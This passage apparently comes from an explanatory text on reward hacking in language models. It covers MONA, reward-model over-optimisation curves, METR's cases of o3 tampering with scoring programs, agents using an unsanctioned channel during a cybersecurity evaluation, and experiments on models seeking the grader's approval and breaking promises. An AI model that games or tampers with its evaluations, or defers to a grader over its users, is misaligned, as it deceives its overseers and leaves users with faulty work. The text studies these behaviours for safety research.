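An overseer who predicts outcomes well can cause the same problem without running the plan. Filan describes an overseer who foresees that a plan will score highly but not that it will do so by bad means. That overseer would approve the first step, while one who didn't foresee the high score would have no reason to, and one who also foresaw the bad means would object. Lindner thinks a person thinking a plan through is unlikely to foresee the score but miss the means, but agrees that this could happen in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. For example, traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high score.

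There is also no general guarantee that the method works. Lindner's team looked for assumptions that would let them prove it does, but found none they considered satisfactory. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that each step towards a harmful result might happen to look best to the overseer. An agent might also pursue a harmful multi-step plan for reasons that its training did not reward.

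MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned a stored answer. The researchers had to discourage this with a penalty for long programs. They recommend making steps small enough for an overseer to judge, which may be difficult when the agent is very capable.

The method also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts and turned out to be excellent. Filan is less sure that MONA would have ruled it out, because the experts took the move seriously once they saw it. The size of this drawback depends on how much better people are at judging ideas than at having them. Filan proposed measuring this by training a Go program on the approval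 of a strong amateur and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

Heath replaced the ideal approver in Camera Dropbox with one learned from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the unintended strategy, and the difference served as approval. In the best run, the agent never used the unintended strategy, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9 per cent of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings with only one seed. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to block the camera and score twice, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath expects that longer training could make the agent competent or bring the unintended strategy back.

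## Language models trained on rewards computed beside them

The parcel robot's camera and counter are separate machines from its arm, but when a language model learns to write software, the program that scores its work may run on the same computer the model is using.

Suppose the warehouse engineers train a language model to write code, and one task is to write a function that reads the postcode from a scanned label. The model issues commands, the computer runs them and returns the output, and the model issues more. A scoring program then runs the finished function on 20 test labels. The true reward depends on whether the function reads every label correctly, but the implemented reward is the share of tests it passes.

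### Where a language-model agent ends

A trained language model is a large set of numbers called weights. Software uses the weights to compute the next piece of text from the context, the text of the task so far. An agent built on such a model usually has tools, such as a command line, and may have files where it keeps notes for later tasks.

| Part | What it does | Can the model's commands change it? |
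|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the response to a given context | Usually not during a task |
| Context | Holds the instructions and everything done so far | Yes, because each command and its output become part of it |
| Memory files | Carry notes from one task to the next | Yes |
| Tools and machine | Carry out the commands | Often |
| Tests and scoring program | Compute the implemented reward | Only if the machine gives the model access |

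Under Sutton and Barto's rule, the agent is the weights and the software that applies them, and everything else in the table is environment. A boundary drawn by function would also include the memory files, as it included Otto's notebook, because a note can change what the model does next as much as retraining would. Frozen weights alone fail Kenton and colleagues' test because they do not adapt, but the weights and the context together may pass, because a model that changes its approach after reading an error message is adapting.

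Gorbachev's *Compound Agents Agenda* distinguishes two reasons for asking what counts as part of an agent. One is to learn how capable the agent can become, and most of that capability is in the weights. The other is to learn what the agent would try to preserve if it tried to preserve itself, which is far less clear. An agent that protected its weights would have a reason to resist retraining, but one that protected its notes might accept retraining as long as the files survived.

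The last row of the table matters most for the reward. If the model can only submit code, it can still exploit flaws in the tests. If it can read the tests, it can write code that works only on those tests. If it can overwrite the scoring program, it can tamper with the reward however good the tests are.

### Over-optimisation curves

Many tasks, such as giving helpful advice, have no tests to check the answer. Developers therefore train a second language model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its scores as the implemented reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens to the true reward as a model optimises such scores harder.

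Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with those of a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

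They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. In both cases they measured the distance from the original model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$, and these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

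The original model has an average gold score of 0, and one unit is a standard deviation. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly further optimisation lowers it.

For best-of-$n$, the distance depends only on $n$, because the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, chosen here for illustration, the formula gives these scores.

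| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which here means about 1,400 answers. Choosing from a million answers gives a worse result than choosing from a hundred. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, so its fit beyond 1,000 was a prediction. They note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

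Larger reward models gave better gold scores. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, so the improvement came from a smaller $\beta$ and a later peak. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the reward models did little better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference.

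When Gao and colleagues optimised language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, the larger model did not exploit the reward's flaws noticeably faster. The gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between predicted and actual reward was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only kept the model from moving as far from its starting point, as early stopping would, though the researchers had some evidence that this result depends on the training settings.

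The curves also help to identify the kind of error. If the errors were independent of quality and normally distributed, as in the simplest selection effect, the true reward would keep rising with the measured one. The gold score fell after its peak, so there must have been some other kind of error.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices between answers as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data fit more than one formula. Models often learn to write longer answers because people tend to prefer them, but correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

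The effect of the amount of data is still unsettled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law relating that number to over-optimisation. The paper turns from the causes of over-optimisation to its effect on the best performance a developer can reach.

In both earlier studies, the gold standard was a language model. A small reward model and a gold model of the same family may share mistakes that a person would notice. The curves measure how far one model's scores can substitute for another's, and over-optimisation as judged by people could begin sooner than the curves show.

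### Model judges and test suites

A reward model gives a score without explaining it. Developers can also ask an ordinary language model to judge an answer, and the judge can be the model being trained. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, judge its own answers during training. After each answer, the model chose a reward from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria. Most of the questions were about the model itself, and each of the 60 runs lasted 600 steps.

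The runs produced models that behaved very differently, although all started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order. One model presented itself as the "Guardian Angel of China", and another produced strings of hyphenated words. In one run, the model learned to praise its own work as "a complete and well-structured draft" that deserved full marks.

That last run is a clear case of gaming, because the model put the praise in its answer, which the judge takes as input. Zhong rewarded the model for giving a valid number as a rating, but not directly for giving a high one. But the judge and the writer share weights, so each update to the writer also changes the judge. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and a model this small is a poor guide to how larger judges behave.

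Test suites have a different weakness, which is that a faulty function can pass every test. Suppose a postcode function misreads a random 5 per cent of labels. It passes all 20 tests with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. If the model writes a correct function in 30 per cent of its attempts and this faulty kind in the rest, about 46 per cent of the functions that earn full reward are faulty. With 100 tests, the share falls to about 1 per cent. But adding tests does not catch a function that contains the expected answers, which the model can write as long as it can see or guess the tests.

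*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four games with deliberate loopholes. One loophole was a poor measure of success, another let the model tamper with the reward, a third let it evaluate itself, and the fourth made compliance depend on the context. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, although nobody had told them to.

### Models that exploited their scoring

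METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes in detail cases of reward hacking by several widely used models. METR, which evaluates AI models, found these cases while testing the models on software and AI research tasks. Most of the examples come from o3, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics processor. The scoring program had already computed the correct result for comparison. o3's program searched the scoring program's memory for that result and returned it. It also switched off a function that the timer relied on, so the work appeared to take almost no time. In another run, o3 submitted an object that redefined "equals" so that any comparison with the correct answer came out as a match. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported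 success.

Replacing the evaluator and disabling the timer are both tampering. Copying the stored result is gaming, because it leaves the scoring process intact, but it was possible only because the model could access the result. More thorough tests would not have stopped any of these exploits.

METR found such behaviour in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or about 30 per cent of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, so it could see how to get around it and was perhaps more likely to think of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of access to the scoring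 function.

These figures are probably too low. On RE-Bench, METR's staff looked for suspiciously high scores and read the runs behind them. On HCAST, where scores cannot exceed 1, another language model flagged suspicious runs for review. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, both found the same two cases, the language model alone found two more, and the score check alone found one. If the two methods miss cases independently, the usual estimate multiplies their counts and divides by the overlap, which gives $4 \times 3 / 2 = 6$ cases, one more than METR found. With numbers this small, the true total could easily be larger.

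Deciding what to count was also hard. On a task about programming contests, o3 often tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed were on the machine. METR counted these attempts, although they could not succeed, because they looked like a strategy that training had rewarded.

The agent steering the boat in CoastRunners had no information that its designers wanted it to finish the race. o3 had much more information about what people want. After o3 produced the plan for the graphics program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploits were legitimate.

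METR also added instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 46 to 88 per cent. METR also thinks o3 could probably tell that the scenario was contrived. People who did METR's tasks were paid for good scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions they used them.

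*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios, including one adapted from RE-Bench. o3 exploited the set-up by far the most, often after being told not to. Claude 3.7 did so more than both the older Claude 3.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4, so newer models were not always worse.

The behaviour has continued in later models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR and Redwood Research also jointly investigated OpenAI agents that took part in a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. They found that the agents had used an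 unsanctioned channel between supposedly separate machines and spent days trying to make the scoring program accept cheats, as Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Learning to cheat can also affect behaviour on other tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, cited by Højmark and colleagues, found in November 2025 that training on open cheating made a model misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. One explanation is that the model learns to treat the scorer's approval as separate from doing the task properly. A remedy called inoculation prompting changes the training instructions to permit the exploit. The rewarded behaviour is then also the requested behaviour, so training does less to teach the model to ignore instructions, though it can still leave the model with undesirable habits.

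METR recommends repairing the scoring program when an exploit is detected, instead of only punishing the model. In the postcode task, the engineers could run the function on one machine and compare its answers on another. The model's code could then no longer redefine what counts as a match, though it could still return wrong answers.

### Testing whether a model seeks reward

METR's evaluations gave the model no reward, so any habit of exploiting the scoring must have come from training. The model might have learned particular tricks that work when test files are nearby, or it might try to find out what the scorer rewards and then do that. Turner objected that training can produce the tricks without teaching the model to look for what is rewarded.

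Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents whatever scores it (the "grader") and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary testing cannot detect this, because a model that tries to satisfy the user and one that tries to satisfy the grader behave identically whenever the same behaviour would satisfy both. The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about the user and about the grader.

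The experiment used two sets of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the results. If both copies write in the style their grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the users'.

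The styles were choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise them as a test.

Let $g$ be how often the model uses a style after reading that the grader prefers it and the other party prefers the alternative, and let $u$ be how often it uses the same style when the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap

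$$\log\frac{g}{1-g} - \log\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

If the model uses double quotation marks 80 per cent of the time when the grader prefers them and 40 per cent when the users do, the gap is $1.39 - (-0.41) = 1.8$. A negative gap would mean that the model uses a style more often when the users prefer it than when the grader does. The logarithm keeps gaps comparable across styles, including those the model already uses almost always or almost never.

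A simpler design that used documents about only one party had failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which European law required a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it adopted the style and behaved just like a model that cared about the law. Documents that set two parties against each other prevent this reasoning.

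To check the improved method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

### Results from o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints of o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training, from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or leadership, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

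A second test concerned honesty. The model had promised a supervisor something and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set this was reversed.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
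|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The later checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate even before it read any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing did not create the behaviour. The 9 per cent rate is striking because a few thousand documents about a grader that rewards honesty were enough to make the model usually keep its promise, even though its leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. If this carries over to real training, a model may stay honest only as long as it expects honesty to score well.

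Training a model on exploits seems to strengthen its tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b shifted by 33 percentage points on average, and a version that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

Other evidence comes from what models write while reasoning. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. A late o3 checkpoint chose to satisfy the grader. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and aimed their final action at satisfying it in 39 to 42 per cent. The two checkpoints differed little, so the evidence for an increase during training comes from the paired documents.

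Anthropic has looked for grader awareness in its models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activity found signs of it in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation had helped the model earn reward.

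*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the increase. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to identify the reason from one negative result, but reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is evidently not enough by itself to produce the increase.

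### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

One difference between training runs is how varied their tasks are. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a simple model to explain why variety might matter. Suppose that on a given task a language model reasons about how to get reward with probability $p$, and otherwise relies on skills specific to that task. If the first approach earns $a$ on average and the second earns $b$, the expected reward is

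$$J = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

We can write each of $p$, $a$ and $b$ as the sigmoid of its own parameter, where a sigmoid is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent then raises the parameter for $p$ at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)(a-b)$, and the parameter for $b$ at a rate proportional to $(1-p)\,b(1-b)$.

Suppose $p = 0.01$, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$. The first rate is about 0.002 and the second about 0.24, so the specific skill improves 120 times as fast. It soon catches up with $a$, and reasoning about reward then has no advantage. In a single environment, reward-seeking that starts out rare can easily lose to the specific skill, even if it works better at first.

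Suppose there are 1,000 environments, and that learning to reason about reward in one carries over to each of the others at a tenth of the strength, while specific skills do not carry over at all. The pressure on $p$ then grows by a factor of $1 + 999 \times 0.1$, or about 101, which brings the first rate to 0.2. Reasoning about reward now spreads about as fast as the specific skills improve, and it may become common before those skills catch up.

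The rarer reward-seeking is at the start of training, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to become dominant. *Physics of RL* finds that this relationship is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The result assumes that reasoning about reward has an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as other skills. One reader objected that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training may therefore favour general competence, and a model with strong general skills has less to gain from working out what the grader rewards.

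Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it on different models and training pipelines.

Strategies other than seeking reward could also carry over from task to task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a family of motives that apply in every context. A model that earns reward only as a means to some long-term goal would also have a motive that applies in every context. But it would need to reason about when to stop pursuing reward. Training never uses that reasoning, so it might disappear, leaving a model that simply seeks reward.

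### Other explanations

A model can exploit its scoring without seeking reward. It may have misread the instructions, learned a habit that certain surroundings trigger, or copied behaviour from text.

Habit is the most serious rival explanation. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing models in terms of computations that particular contexts activate, such as Turner's trash-grabbing routine. A coding model might have a routine of reading any test file it finds and doing whatever makes the tests pass. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments and found that salient features drive how behaviour generalises. In a well-known example that Højmark and colleagues mention, an agent earned reward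 for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run right. Test files may be as prominent in coding tasks as the right-hand end was in that game.

The two main studies differ in which explanations they can rule out.

| Explanation | METR's questions and added instructions | Højmark and colleagues' paired documents |
|---|---|---|
| The model misunderstood the task | Unlikely where o3 itself judged that its plan went against the user's intention | Unlikely for promises, which were explicit |
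| Visible tests trigger a fixed habit | Possible | Cannot explain why two copies behave differently on the same task |
| The model copies behaviour it has read about | Possible | Unlikely, since the documents described preferences and not what models do |
| The model takes the grader's wishes as a clue to the user's | Possible on tasks where o3 defended its exploit | Unlikely, because the documents set the two against each other |
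| The model pursues reward as a means to another goal | Possible | Possible |

The paired documents therefore provide much stronger evidence of reward-seeking than METR's cases, but about a narrower range of behaviour. The evidence comes from coding tasks, and the same model might ignore graders in ordinary conversation. The documents about the grader might also have been more persuasive than the others for reasons unrelated to reward. The researchers matched the documents in length, number and tone to reduce this risk, and a difference in persuasiveness alone would not easily explain why the gap grew during training.

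METR's results could also be due partly to a fixed habit and partly to reward-seeking. An experiment could separate the two by leaving the test files in place while giving the model good reason to think that they no longer affect its score. A model with a fixed habit would keep exploiting the files, while a reward-seeker would look for whatever had replaced them.

The same training could also leave different models with different motives. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training determines a model's motives less tightly than its actions, because several motives can lead to the same rewarded action. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores how a model's starting point might determine which motive it ends up with. In its toy model, a pattern that is already common when reinforcement learning begins has an advantage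 over rarer ones. The formula for $p$ has the same property, since $p(1-p)$ is tiny when $p$ is close to zero. Two developers could therefore use identical tasks and graders and end up with one model that seeks reward and another that does not.
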